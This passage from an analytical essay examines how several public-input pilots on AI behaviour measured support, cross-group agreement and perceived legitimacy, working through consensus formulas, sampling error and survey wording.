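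It is less clear what this majority was willing to accept. Voters saw one policy and could support it or not, but they didn't compare it with another draft or with OpenAI's existing rules. At OpenAI's demo day for grantees in September 2023, a member of the Generative Social Choice team pointed out that when a question allows only two levels of approval, its wording determines how much a person has to like something before approving it. "Is this acceptable?" will get more yeses than "Is this a good policy?", and neither question distinguishes people who are enthusiastic from people who can just about live with the result.

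Endorsement rates also don't show how strongly people objected. According to OpenAI, every Collective Dialogues session included a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. An endorsement rate counts them the same as somebody with a minor complaint about the wording.

OpenAI also reported that many of its grant teams saw public opinion change often, sometimes from day to day, so a single vote may not hold for long. Participants seem to have expected their policies to need updating, since several groups came up with a clause saying that the policy should be revised regularly as AI develops and new issues arise. The clause got 85% support on average. People who approved a policy containing it were also agreeing that the policy should be revised.

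### Approving the parts and ratifying the whole

Collective Constitutional AI held no such vote. The researchers went straight from selecting and editing statements to training, and Huang and colleagues report no vote on the finished constitution by the original participants or a new sample.

The 275 statements left after moderation received an average of about 139 votes each, from a total of 38,252. The figure of 34 votes per statement mentioned earlier counts all 1,127 submissions. The average participant cast 38 votes, and so judged about a seventh of the 275 statements. If the voters on each statement were a random selection of the sample, a statement with 80% agreement would have a margin of error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to separate popular statements from unpopular ones, but not to determine which of two similarly popular statements deserved the last place in the constitution.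 Statements that arrived late probably had fewer votes than average, since fewer participants were left to see them.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts 75 principles in the finished constitution and calls the method a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most of the participants would govern. But most participants never saw a typical statement, so the case for calling it popular rests on the roughly 14% who voted on it. Support among those voters was high, because the selection rule required estimated agreement of at least 72% in each of the two opinion groups.

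Even if everyone had voted on every statement, the votes wouldn't show whether people would have approved the constitution. Suppose a document has ten clauses and a different tenth of the public opposes each one. Every clause has 90% support, but nobody agrees with all ten. The document would pass unanimously if everyone were willing to accept one clause they dislike, and would get no votes if nobody were. The clause votes are identical in both cases, so the only way to find out is to ask people about the whole document.

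Some experimental evidence suggests that people judge a complete constitution differently from its individual principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) generated constitutions for AI models with two methods and showed participants principles from each. Participants had little preference for either method when they saw the principles one at a time, but when they compared complete constitutions, they preferred those from one method on every measure. The paper concludes that how principles fit together affects whether people approve, and recommends that developers check a constitution with the people it is meant to represent before training on it. It also warns against treating its own selection scores as support from stakeholders, who never saw the principles being scored. Collective Constitutional AI's scores have a stronger basis because they come from votes by real people, but those people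 voted before the team merged and reworded the statements.

Anthropic published some of the statements that didn't make it into the constitution. "AI should not give advice" and "AI should be an ordained minister" had too little support overall. Two other statements failed because the opinion groups didn't agree on them. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other, contradicting it, was that individual liberty should come before collective welfare. A participant who cared a lot about this conflict would have noticed that the constitution includes neither statement only by reading the finished document, which nobody asked them to do.

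Some of the adopted principles can also conflict. Under the constitution, the model should choose the friendliest response and also the most unbiased and objective one, and these may differ when somebody asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. Nearly everyone could vote for both principles without agreeing on which should take priority. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included principles independently and left the trade-offs to the model. A vote on the whole constitution wouldn't have settled the trade-offs either, but it would have shown whether people were happy to leave them to the model.

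### Aligned's 93%

Aligned reports the highest figure of the three, 93% "overall support" for its 30 guidelines, but gives the least information about it. The abstract doesn't explain how Shaotran and colleagues calculated the figure. It could mean that 93% of participants approved the complete list, which would make it comparable to the Collective Dialogues figures. It could also be the average approval rate for individual guidelines, which would be compatible with almost any level of support for the whole list.

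More is known about how guidelines got onto the list. According to an attendee's notes from the demo day, *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), a participant proposes a guideline, AI rewrites it to avoid partisan language, and a bridging algorithm looks for consensus. In its repository of the grant teams' code, OpenAI (2023) describes this as a "community notes" algorithm, after the system that lets users of X (formerly Twitter) add context to one another's posts. Community Notes used to judge whether a note was helpful by majority rule. In March 2022 it switched to a method that gives more weight to agreement between raters with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

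The team therefore put guidelines on the list because people liked them, which partly explains the high support for the list.

This effect can be large. Suppose participants propose 100 guidelines and support for them is spread evenly, with 1% for the least popular, 2% for the next and so on up to 100%. Average support is about 50%, so the public disagrees about a great deal. Yet the 30 most popular guidelines average 85.5% support. That figure would be accurate for those 30 guidelines, but if a team reported it alone, readers could easily conclude that the public largely agreed about how AI should behave.

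Selection can also exaggerate support for the list itself. Suppose all 100 guidelines have exactly 80% support in the population, and 50 randomly chosen people rate each one. By chance, some guidelines will score close to 90% and others close to 70%. If the team keeps the 30 with the highest scores, their average will be about 86%. With a new set of raters, it would fall back to 80%, because the guidelines on the list were never more popular than the others. This error shrinks as more people rate each guideline.

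A fresh vote like the one Collective Dialogues held would correct the second error. It wouldn't correct the first, but it doesn't need to, because the exercise was meant to find popular guidelines. To judge how much people agreed about AI in general, though, a reader would also need to know how many guidelines the algorithm rejected and how much support those had. Readers can do this for Collective Constitutional AI because the team published the votes on the statements it rejected as well as the ones it kept.

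## Agreement across parties and opinion groups

If 80% of the public supports a policy, the endorsement rate doesn't show whether the opponents come from every group in equal proportion or all belong to one religious minority. The difference matters because output legitimacy requires results to be fair to the groups concerned, and because a minority that unanimously opposes a policy is more likely to resist it. All three main pilots therefore looked for agreement between groups, but they used different methods and divided people up differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

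### Three formulas

Huang and colleagues chose statements for the public constitution by group-aware consensus. Polis estimates the share of each opinion group that agrees with a statement, then multiplies the shares together. With two groups, *A* and *B*, the formula is:

group-aware consensus = (share of *A* that agrees) × (share of *B* that agrees)

The score is 1 if everyone in both groups agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees, regardless of how the other group votes. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, because only agree votes count towards each group's share. Scores for the 275 statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70.

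The cut-off for the constitution was 0.723, slightly above the median, so fewer than half of the statements were included. It came from matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so it doesn't mark a point at which agreement becomes consensus. With fewer ideas to match, the cut-off would have been higher.

Konya and colleagues used the lowest level of support found in any group, which they call bridging support:

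bridging support = the smallest of *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ

Here each *s* is one group's support. The formula resembles the philosopher John Rawls's rule of judging a society by its worst-off members, with groups in place of individuals. The team first applied it to estimated votes to choose which written answers GPT-4 would turn into clauses. They later applied it to the real votes on the finished policies. Overall support for those policies was 75% to 81%, and bridging support was 70% to 75% across groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and party.

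Huang and colleagues also created a polarization index:

polarization index = 1 − |share that agrees − share that disagrees|

The index is 1 when the two sides tie and 0 when everyone votes the same way, so a statement that nearly everyone rejects scores as low as one that nearly everyone accepts. The median was 0.25, which with no passes would mean a split of 87.5% to 12.5%. Because a statement that everyone passed on would get the maximum score of 1, the team also calculated an adjusted version, which multiplies the index by the share of votes that weren't passes. The adjusted median was 0.23.

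### Two statements scored three ways

Suppose one group has 700 people and another has 300, and nobody passes. Statement X has a high rate of agreement in the larger group and a lower rate in the smaller one, while statement Y has the same rate in both.

| | Statement X | Statement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the group of 700 | 95% | 82% |
| Agreement in the group of 300 | 60% | 82% |
| Overall agreement | 84.5% | 82% |
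| Bridging support | 60% | 82% |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Polarization index | 0.31 | 0.36 |

X would win a straight vote by 25 people, but 120 of the 300 people in the smaller group oppose it. Y scores much higher on bridging support and group-aware consensus, yet it also has the higher polarization index, which makes it look more divisive. The index is higher because Y has slightly more opponents in total (180 to X's 155), and the formula doesn't account for which group they belong to. The median of 0.25 in the Anthropic pilot therefore shows that most votes were lopsided, but it can't show that the two opinion groups agreed.

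Neither statement would have made it into the public constitution. Even Y, with 82% in both groups, falls short of 0.723.

Multiplying the shares can also rank statements differently from taking the lowest share. A statement supported by everyone in one group and 73% of the other scores 0.73 on group-aware consensus and is included, while one supported by 84% of each group scores 0.71 and is not. Bridging support would rank the second statement higher, at 84% to 73%. Under group-aware consensus, higher support in one group can make up for lower support in the other.

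The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows. If 85% of every group agrees, the score is 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five. If Polis had found five groups in the Anthropic pilot, a statement would have needed about 94% agreement in each to reach 0.723. A policy with 75% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans would have a bridging support of 75% but a group-aware consensus of 0.42, which looks like low support. The minimum also tends to fall as groups are added, because a new group may have lower support than the others, but it falls more slowly.

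Konya and colleagues criticise their own formula because it takes no account of the size of groups and depends entirely on the least agreeable one. They propose a weighted average that covers a range of alternatives:

score = Σ *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ ÷ Σ *w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ^β × e^(α(*b* − *a*ⱼ))

In this formula, *a*ⱼ is a group's agreement, *s*ⱼ is its share of the population and *b* is the lowest agreement in any group. A higher β gives more weight to large groups, and a higher α gives more weight to groups that agree less. With α at 0 and β at 1, the score is ordinary overall agreement. With a very large α and β at 0, it is *b*.

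With β fixed at 1, X beats Y until α reaches about 0.9, and Y beats X above that. The mathematics doesn't determine whether α should be 0.5 or 2, so somebody has to decide how much a reluctant minority should count. Konya and colleagues call the choice an open question whose answer may depend on the situation.

### Opinion groups without party labels

Polis groups people by their votes, so the organisers don't have to guess in advance which divisions matter. This is useful for a topic like chatbot behaviour, where the main disagreement might have nothing to do with age or party. But agreement across these groups doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats agree.

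Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI "could potentially transcend partisan divides", because polarization was low and consensus high. But they had no direct evidence about parties, since they had no party quota and no demographic breakdown of the votes.

Comparing agreement across opinion groups can completely hide a large difference between parties. Suppose there are two opinion groups of 500 people, each half Democratic and half Republican. If all the Democrats and 60% of the Republicans in each group agree with a statement, agreement is 80% in both groups, even though the parties are 40 points apart.

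If the parties had disagreed strongly about most of the statements, the clustering would probably have picked up the pattern, and the opinion groups would have started to resemble the parties. The high scores are therefore some evidence against a partisan split across the whole conversation, but they don't rule out partisan disagreement about particular principles.

The scores also depend on what people chose to write about. Participants repeated popular ideas, and the moderators left in many near-duplicates, which the researchers merged only after the vote. The researchers list 13 statements about accuracy and honesty and 10 about objectivity. Each statement counts separately towards the median, so repeated versions of an idea that nearly everyone likes can raise the apparent level of agreement.

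The more contentious ideas often came from the researchers, who had tagged eight of their 21 example statements as potentially controversial. Seven of the eight have no counterpart in the finished constitution. These include statements about free speech, historical injustices, marginalized communities and support for democracy, as well as the two conflicting statements about the common good and individual liberty. The participants may have agreed so much partly because few of them raised the subjects on which Americans usually disagree.

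Individual scores are also rough. If the two opinion groups were equally large and voted equally often, the average statement got about 70 votes from each, so a score near the cut-off would have a margin of error of about 0.10.

### Party support in Collective Dialogues

Collective Dialogues has the best evidence of agreement between parties. Each of its three policies had at least 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. These figures come from actual votes by a new sample of participants who had stated their party. One of the policies covered vaccine information, which the team chose as a topic because it was politically divisive.

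Konya and colleagues defined their demographic groups so that each had at least 100 members. A group of 100 with 72% support has a margin of error of about 9 points. Random error usually makes bridging support too low, because bridging support is the lowest result among the groups. Suppose support is exactly 75% in the population for each of 20 separate groups. If 100 people are sampled from each group, the lowest result will typically be around 67%. The effect would have been smaller in the real groups, because they overlapped and many were larger. Still, a minimum of 70% to 75% is compatible with very little difference between the groups.

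Because a group needs at least 100 members to appear separately, the team would have to combine a small religious minority with other people or leave it out of the comparison. In a broader category, even unanimous opposition from its members would barely affect the result. The figures also divide people by only one trait at a time, so they can't show whether, for example, older Republicans without a degree felt differently from Republicans in general.

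Some minorities don't correspond to a demographic group. One example may be the few participants in every session who objected on principle to restricting an assistant's answers. If they were spread across ages, races and parties, they would lower support slightly in every group without making it low in any one group. Clustering people by their votes, which Konya and colleagues mention as an alternative way to define groups, might have found them if there were enough of them.

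The parties agreed on a clause of the vaccine policy that tells the assistant to trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two contradict each other. Someone who trusts vaccines can support this because it puts science first, while someone who distrusts them may like that it ranks the manufacturers lower. They can support the clause without agreeing about vaccines, and that may be enough for a policy on how an assistant handles sources. But the vote measured support for the text before anyone had seen the answers it would produce. A sceptic might like the clause less after seeing the assistant repeatedly cite journals in favor of vaccination.

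OpenAI reports that Energize.AI and Recursive Public also designed their processes to find proposals with strong support across polarized groups, but the party figures in its summary come from Collective Dialogues. Energize.AI's Aligned platform used a method modelled on Community Notes, which places raters on a continuous scale by how they vote instead of sorting them into groups. People at opposite ends of that scale do not necessarily belong to opposing parties.

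### Republicans and Democrats in the moral graph

The moral graph experiment matched its sample on party but used no formula for agreement between groups. *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the experiment by the Meaning Alignment Institute, describes the graph as a bridging result obtained "without any bridging math". The report acknowledges that Republicans and Democrats submitted slightly different values, but claims that members of both parties often recognised some third value as wiser than their own, even when they disagreed about abortion.

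Klingefjord and colleagues' paper describes the rule for drawing an arrow as a simple majority, but the earlier report sets out two stricter tests. The team discards an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers are too scattered. Participants could answer that the character in the story had become wiser, that the character had become less wise, that the two values were unrelated, or that they weren't sure. The team measures the scatter with entropy, which is zero if everyone gives the same answer and highest if all four answers are equally common.

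Neither test takes party into account. If 12 Democrats say that a character became wiser and three Republicans say the opposite, agreement is 80%. That might well be enough for an arrow, even though every Republican disagreed.

Of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, the Meaning Alignment Institute dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. This is limited evidence of agreement, because GPT-4 had already selected pairs of values in which one could plausibly be a wiser version of the other. Participants also read stories written to make the change look like progress, and few readers of such a story would conclude that the character had become less wise. The team could have tested the stories' influence by also having GPT-4 write versions in which the same characters moved in the opposite direction. If participants approved of those too, the persuasiveness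 of the stories would explain much of the agreement.

The two dropped arrows also don't include any that failed because the answers were too scattered, and the 71 candidates don't account for all 100 arrows in the final graph. Klingefjord and colleagues say they left out unresolved conflicts about 4% of the time. They also found one small cycle, a set of arrows that leads back to where it started, so no value in it can be the wisest. They ignored those arrows when they combined the results.

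To confirm that the parties converged, the team searched the data for cases in which a Republican had chosen one value, a Democrat had chosen another, and both judged the same third value wiser than the one they had chosen. This is a reasonable way to find examples of common ground but a poor way to measure how much there is, because one such pair is enough for a match and the search doesn't count the people who disagreed.

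Suppose ten Republicans compare A with C, ten Democrats compare B with C, and only three in each group say that C is wiser. Nine pairs of a Republican and a Democrat would then fit the pattern, even though 70% of each group rejected C. To measure convergence, the team would have to compare the percentages of Republicans and Democrats who endorsed each arrow.

There were too few votes to compare the parties on each arrow. The 500 participants judged three stories each, which gives at most 1,500 judgments, or an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 arrows. The average would be lower if some of those votes were on candidate arrows that were rejected. If a third of the voters on an arrow were Republicans, it would have about five Republican votes. Even if all five said yes, the true share of Republicans who agreed could be as low as about half. If four out of five voters in one party said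 yes and two out of five in the other did, that would be weak evidence of a difference between the parties.

The votes probably weren't spread evenly between the parties either. The software showed participants the stories most closely related to their own values. This makes sense if people judge familiar values better, but the voters on an arrow were therefore not a random selection of the sample. The people voting on an arrow between two religious values, for example, would mostly have been those who had brought up religion. If the parties raised different concerns, as the team says they did to some extent, some arrows may have had hardly any voters from one party.

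Combining all the arrows would give a more reliable answer. If Republicans cast 500 of the 1,500 votes, the share of their votes that matched the majority would have a margin of error of about 4 points, and the team could compare it with the Democrats' share. The comparison would show whether one party found the graph less convincing overall, but not whether the parties agreed on any particular value, such as one for advising the Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants also reported gaining respect for one another, but they could have done so without sharing each other's values.

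### Agreement on vague wording

A formula that favors agreement between groups also favors wording that each group can interpret in its own way. Suppose one group thinks fairness means treating everyone identically, and another thinks it means giving extra help to people who start with less. "The AI should be fair" might get 95% agreement in each group, for a group-aware consensus of 0.90. A statement that spelled out either meaning might get 90% in one group and 40% in the other, for a score of 0.36. Only the vague statement would get into a constitution, although it leaves the disagreement unresolved.

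Several principles in the public constitution are vague. They ask for the response with "the most good qualities," or the one that is most worthwhile or most acceptable. Klingefjord and colleagues criticize the Anthropic pilot for this vagueness, but they also have a deeper objection to bridging. They argue that people's values improve with experience, so the wisest value on a subject may be one that few people hold yet. Looking for what everyone already accepts would miss that value and find "the fat middle of wisdom" instead.

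Some of their evidence is weaker. They list "The AI should not give advice" among the statements the pilot put forward as shared values, but that statement failed for lack of support. They also list a statement about rectifying historical injustices, which was one of the researchers' own example statements and isn't in the constitution.

Vagueness also occurs without bridging. Anthropic's staff wrote a constitution without any public vote, and in it they instructed the model to make its response "wise, peaceful, and ethical" above all. In the public pilot, participants had to propose general rules without seeing examples of a model's behaviour, which makes general answers likely whatever formula is used afterwards. Huang and colleagues suggest asking more specific questions, supplying templates or having people judge particular cases.

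Collective Dialogues is the best evidence that bridging can produce specific rules if people have specific proposals to vote on. It selected answers by their support in the least supportive group, and its policies still contain quite specific rules. For example, the assistant should not suggest that a user may be dying unless it is urging them to call emergency services. GPT-4 and the experts supplied some of this precision, but the public approved the finished text.

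Requiring agreement across groups can't produce a rule where the groups disagree. Konya and colleagues accept that their process doesn't directly handle issues that need a decision but lack consensus. They suggest ranking proposals by ordinary approval in such cases. Leaving a contested subject out of the policy doesn't avoid the decision, because users will ask about it anyway and the model will respond somehow.

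The moral graph's solution is to make values more precise, so that two people who endorse the same card should have much the same thing in mind. But one interview published by Klingefjord and colleagues shows how a card can leave out a disagreement. A Christian participant opposed to abortion talked about relying on the Bible, and GPT-4 drafted a card under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted this for Christians but refused to have the chatbot encourage Muslims or Buddhists in their faiths. The interviewer replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users and asked again. The participant finally answered yes, "but only with fellow Christians".

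The card in the transcript has no such restriction. A Muslim participant could endorse it too, and the two would then appear to share a value, even though the interviewee had explicitly refused to apply it to Muslims. The interviewer's assurance also conflicted with the project's aim of building one model for everybody. This is a single interview, and the authors chose it because it began with the most ideological answer in the study. But agreement from such participants would matter most for a claim about bridging political divides.

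### A slate of different views

Another grant team assumed that people will disagree. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish, Paul Gölz, Ariel Procaccia and their colleagues introduced a process that produces a short list of statements, called a slate, in which each statement represents an equal share of the participants. With 100 people and a slate of five, each statement represents 20 people, who may strongly disagree with the other four statements.

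Participants first give their opinions in their own words. A language model then predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and writes new statements to suit a given set of people. In each round, the process looks for the group of 20 people and the statement that make the lowest predicted rating within the group as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the remaining 80, and so on until the slate is full.

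Like bridging support, this method depends on who is least satisfied. Bridging support takes the minimum across groups that may oppose one another, which pushes the result towards common ground, whereas Fish and her colleagues take the minimum within a group that the process formed from people who think alike. Their statements can therefore be as distinctive as the group's views.

The team proved that the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. For *n* participants and *k* statements, this condition requires a way of assigning people to statements, about *n*/*k* to each, that leaves no group of at least *n*/*k* people with a shared complaint. A group has such a complaint if every member would rate the same possible statement at or above a certain level but rates their assigned statement below that level.

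In the earlier example of 700 and 300 people, a slate of ten would have one statement for every 100 participants. If everyone in the smaller group rated the same view highly, the condition would guarantee them at least three statements that they rated equally highly. Under majority rule, they could get none. The guarantee doesn't cover very small groups, so with a slate of five, a view held by 5% of participants might not appear at all.

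The proof assumes that the language model predicts ratings and writes statements perfectly. A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), extends the proof to models that make errors. It also allows some statements, such as longer ones, to require more supporters. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β, and new statements can fall short of the best possible one by up to δ, the guarantee weakens by 2β + δ. For example, if both errors are at most half a point on the rating scale, a group could be missing out on a statement that its members would rate up to 1.5 points higher. Other shortcomings in the model's writing mean that a group must be larger before the guarantee protects it. Measuring how large the errors are requires tests with real people.

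The team tried the process in a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. Of 100 participants, 93 said that a slate of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. This result differs from the 93% overall support that Energize.AI reported for its guidelines, because a participant could feel represented by one statement on the slate and reject the rest. The same result would be possible even if the participants formed five groups that agreed on nothing. A developer could use the slate to offer several versions of a chatbot or to describe the range of public opinion. To train a single model, the developer would still have to decide what the model should do when the statements conflict.

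## How participants rated fairness, trust and representation

The 93 people who felt represented by the slate were giving their own opinion of the result. Other grant teams surveyed participants after a session, asking whether they had enjoyed it, trusted the process or felt it captured their views. The answers are direct evidence of perceived legitimacy, but their meaning depends on the exact question and on whether the respondents had lost anything.

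### Questions, scales and cut-offs

At the end of every Collective Dialogues session, Konya and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with three statements. Across all sessions, 87% agreed that the experience was enjoyable or meaningful, 75% that they trusted the process, and 79% that they expected the team to use their contributions appropriately.

The Inclusive.AI team asked participants to rate almost the same statements on a seven-point scale after an experiment on stereotypes in AI-generated images. One statement was "The experience was enjoyable or meaningful", another began "I would trust this process to determine the stereotypical bias in AI design", and the last began "I believe my contributions will be used appropriately" (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026, *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*). In the moral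 graph experiment, Klingefjord and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement.

| Project | What participants rated | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Dialogues | The experience was enjoyable or meaningful | 87% |
| Collective Dialogues | Trust in the process | 75% |
| Collective Dialogues | The team will use my input appropriately | 79% |
| Moral graph experiment | Feeling well represented | 89.1% |
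| Moral graph experiment | Learning about other people's values | 70.3% |
| Moral graph experiment | Gaining respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Moral graph experiment | My value has a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| Inclusive.AI | The experience was enjoyable or meaningful | 86%, or 96% with "somewhat agree" |
| Inclusive.AI | Trust in the process | 72%, or 86% with "somewhat agree" |
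| Inclusive.AI | My input will be used appropriately | 81%, or 91% with "somewhat agree" |

In the Inclusive.AI rows, trust is 72% if only "agree" and "strongly agree" count, and 86% if "somewhat agree" counts too. Konya and colleagues write that participants "tended to" trust their process, which suggests that their 75% includes mild agreement. If so, it is 11 points below the comparable Inclusive.AI figure of 86%, rather than 3 points above the 72%.

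The experiment by Sharma and colleagues had 177 participants, but the published percentages and average scores fit a total of 138 respondents, so 39 people apparently didn't answer. Of the 138, 100 agreed or strongly agreed that they trusted the process. If the other 39 all distrusted it, the share would fall from 72% to 56%. (The journal's percentages for this statement add up to 104.5%, but the error appears to be in the small figures for disagreement.) If the tenth of Collective Dialogues recruits who dropped out had all stayed and distrusted the process, trust there would have been about 68%. Both worst cases are unlikely, but people who leave early are probably less satisfied than those who stay.

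The wording causes other problems. "Enjoyable or meaningful" combines two questions, so people could agree whether they found the session dull but important or fun but pointless. The statement about contributions depends on what a company does later, and a participant can trust a vote but still expect the company to ignore it. One blind participant in the Inclusive.AI experiment doubted that "developers will do the right thing", given the other pressures on them.

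Each participant had seen only one stage of the process, so before asking for ratings, Konya and colleagues explained its overall goal and how the session fitted into it. People in the opening session rated their trust in the process when most of it hadn't happened yet. GPT-4 hadn't drafted any clauses and no expert had revised them, so these participants' answers partly reflected how the team had described the process.

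Konya and colleagues also asked participants, before and after some of the sessions, whether the public has useful insights for guiding how AI assistants answer difficult questions. The share saying yes rose every time. Reading other people's answers may well have raised participants' opinion of the public, which would support input legitimacy. Participants may also have been reluctant to dismiss the kind of insights they had just spent a session providing.

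### Feeling represented by a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues quote one survey question in full: "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" The finding that 89.1% felt well represented probably comes from this question. The question is about a participant's own contributions. Someone's card could express their concerns perfectly and still end up at the bottom of the moral graph, so a yes doesn't mean they felt represented by the result.

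The team also checked whether people who began with slogans felt less well represented. A language model rated how ideological each participant's opening message was, and the researchers found no correlation between these ratings and answers to the survey question. This is evidence that the interviewer was not talking committed people out of their beliefs, or at least that those people did not notice and object to it.

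After each interview, GPT-4 wrote a card, and the software searched for an existing card that expressed the same value. If it found one, it showed the participant that card instead, so some participants saw a card that wasn't based only on their own interview. In a later check, 95% said the merged card represented them well.

The 95% could mean that many people share the same values, or that the cards were general enough to suit almost anyone. In what psychologists call the Barnum effect, people tend to accept a vague, flattering description of their personality as accurate, even when everyone else has received the same one. The team could have tested for this by showing some participants a card chosen at random from other people's interviews. If 80% had said the random card represented them well, the 95% would mean much less.

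The software also showed participants cards from several scenarios and asked which values would be wise to apply in the scenario they had chosen. They picked only about 38% of the cards, but they picked cards written for other scenarios just as often as cards written for their own. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize to new situations, though very vague cards would produce the same pattern.

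The figure for respect may not measure respect across party lines. In the summary of its early report on the experiment, the Meaning Alignment Institute says that 75% of participants gained substantial respect for people "across the political divide". Further down, it describes the question as asking whether people gained respect for other participants when they saw their values. A Democrat could say yes after reading cards mostly from Democrats.

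Still, the institute found that participants from both parties gave favorable ratings. Republicans felt more strongly than Democrats that their values expressed what they cared about, and were more likely to trust the process to create a wise version of ChatGPT. Democrats reported a larger gain in respect. The survey showed no sign that the process put conservatives off, though it could easily have done so, since AI researchers built it and it had a chatbot question people about abortion.

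### Three descriptions of the same 89%

Klingefjord and colleagues describe their best-known fairness result in three ways. In the abstract, they write that 89% of participants thought the final moral graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. In the section on legitimacy, they write that 89% agreed their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. In an appendix on ideology, they describe the 89% as people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own.

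The question about a fair position is almost certainly the one the team asked. The legitimacy section explains what participants saw, and the appendix cites that section as the source of its figure. Each participant saw their own value next to two neighbors from the final graph, one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise.

The abstract's claim is therefore too strong. Someone who has seen three of the 85 values can judge whether their own seems to be in the right place, but not whether the whole graph is fair, because they don't know which values ranked highest in other contexts or whether some group's values are all near the bottom.

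The appendix's version describes a different attitude. Suppose a participant's card is about instilling discipline in children, and the graph ranks igniting curiosity above it. She might have come to agree that curiosity is wiser, or she might still think discipline is better but accept the ranking because other people's judgments count as much as hers. She would call the position fair in both cases, but only in the second does she still disagree with the result and accept that others outvoted her.

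The difference matters because legitimacy is supposed to give people a reason to accept decisions they disagree with. Suppose 89 of 100 respondents call their position fair, including everyone who now prefers the winning value. If 60 people now prefer that value, 29 of the 40 who still disagree accept the result, or 73%. If 80 people now prefer it, only 9 of the 20 who still disagree accept the result, or 45%. To distinguish these cases, the team needed to ask participants which value they now preferred as well as whether their position was fair.

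The display may also have made participants more likely to answer yes. It showed them one value judged less wise than their own and one judged wiser, which is easier to accept than seeing only the wiser one. No value ranks above those at the top of the graph, and the paper doesn't explain what their supporters saw. If the 89% includes them, some of the people who answered yes held a winning value.

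Nobody could see the final graph until everyone had voted, so the team presumably had to contact participants again. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report how many replied, and people who had enjoyed the experiment were probably more likely to respond.

### The moral graph against Polis

High ratings for one method mean more if another method gets lower ones. Klingefjord and colleagues compared moral graph elicitation with their two Polis sessions of 300 people each. In one session, they repeated the Anthropic pilot's request for help picking rules for a chatbot and started participants off with 25 of that pilot's statements. In the other, they asked how ChatGPT should respond to the Christian girl considering an abortion, and used 25 opening replies from the moral graph interviews as starting statements.

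The team asked all participants follow-up questions. Moral graph elicitation scored higher than Polis on all the relevant ones, which covered trust in the process and whether participants' submissions captured what they cared about. With 500 people in one group and 300 in the other, a gap of more than about 6 or 7 points on a question would be unlikely to arise by chance.

The cause of the difference is harder to establish. Moral graph participants mostly talked with a chatbot that asked about their lives and adjusted its questions to their answers. In the published interview, the chatbot repeatedly thanks the participant and ends by calling her contribution "invaluable". Polis participants voted on short statements by strangers. People may prefer a process that responds to them individually, regardless of what happens to their answers afterwards.

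The moral graph process took a median of 15 minutes. If the Polis sessions were shorter, participants had less time to think about the subject and invested less effort in the outcome. Moral graph participants also chose one of three scenarios, whereas each Polis session had a fixed topic. Some people who would rather not discuss abortion could therefore avoid it in the moral graph process but not in Polis.

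The Polis session on abortion is the fairer comparison because its subject was at least similar. But its participants voted on people's first replies, while moral graph participants saw cards that GPT-4 had developed from such replies during interviews. In one moral graph interview, the first reply told the girl that she would be committing murder. GPT-4 spent the rest of the interview turning that reply into a card about religious guidance, which other participants would have seen. Given this editing, it would not be surprising if moral graph participants thought better of what they read.

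If people feel better represented after an interviewer helps them express themselves, that advantage comes from the interview. Klingefjord and colleagues could reasonably answer that the editing is part of moral graph elicitation and so counts in its favor. But a Polis session in which people voted on GPT-4's cards might have received equally high ratings without any moral graph. A fairer test would give everyone the same interview, then randomly assign half to vote on cards and half to judge stories about wisdom.

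The comparison also favored moral graph elicitation, though not necessarily because of bad faith. Its inventors ran both processes, chose the survey questions, and put far more work into its interface than into the other one. A question about values also naturally suits a process designed to elicit them.

The question about a fair position had no Polis counterpart. Klingefjord and colleagues say the answers show a kind of output legitimacy that direct voting can't achieve, since only winning votes contribute directly to a vote's result. They could have tested this, because Polis records how much support each statement receives. If they had shown participants their own statement between a more popular one and a less popular one, many might have said its position was fair.

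The comparison is reasonable evidence that participants prefer the moral graph process as a whole to voting on short statements, but weak evidence that they see the graph as a more legitimate way to combine what people said.

### Changing the voting rule at random

Inclusive.AI ran a better-controlled comparison, in which participants discussed the same topic on the same platform and only the voting rules differed. The 177 participants were 102 people from Global South countries, such as Bangladesh, India and Nigeria, and 75 blind people in the United States.

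Participants looked at images that OpenAI's DALL·E had generated for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO" and discussed them with a chatbot, then with one another. They then voted on how to update the model by dividing tokens among four options: leave it alone, use more information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add flags or tags to requests.

The team randomly varied the voting method and the distribution of voting power. In weighted voting, which the paper also calls ranked voting, each token counts as one vote. In quadratic voting, the number of votes an option gets from a participant is the square root of the number of tokens they put on it, so four tokens give two votes and nine give three. Each extra token on the same option therefore adds less. To vary voting power, the team either gave everyone the same number of tokens or gave 80% of the tokens to a fifth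 of the participants.

Suppose 100 people share 10,000 tokens in the unequal version. The favored 20 have 400 each and the other 80 have 25 each. If everyone spends all their tokens on one option, the favored group casts 80% of the votes under weighted voting. Under quadratic voting, each favored member casts 20 votes and everyone else casts five, so each group casts 400 votes in total. This cuts the favored group's share to 50%, but each of its members still has four times as many votes as a person outside the group.

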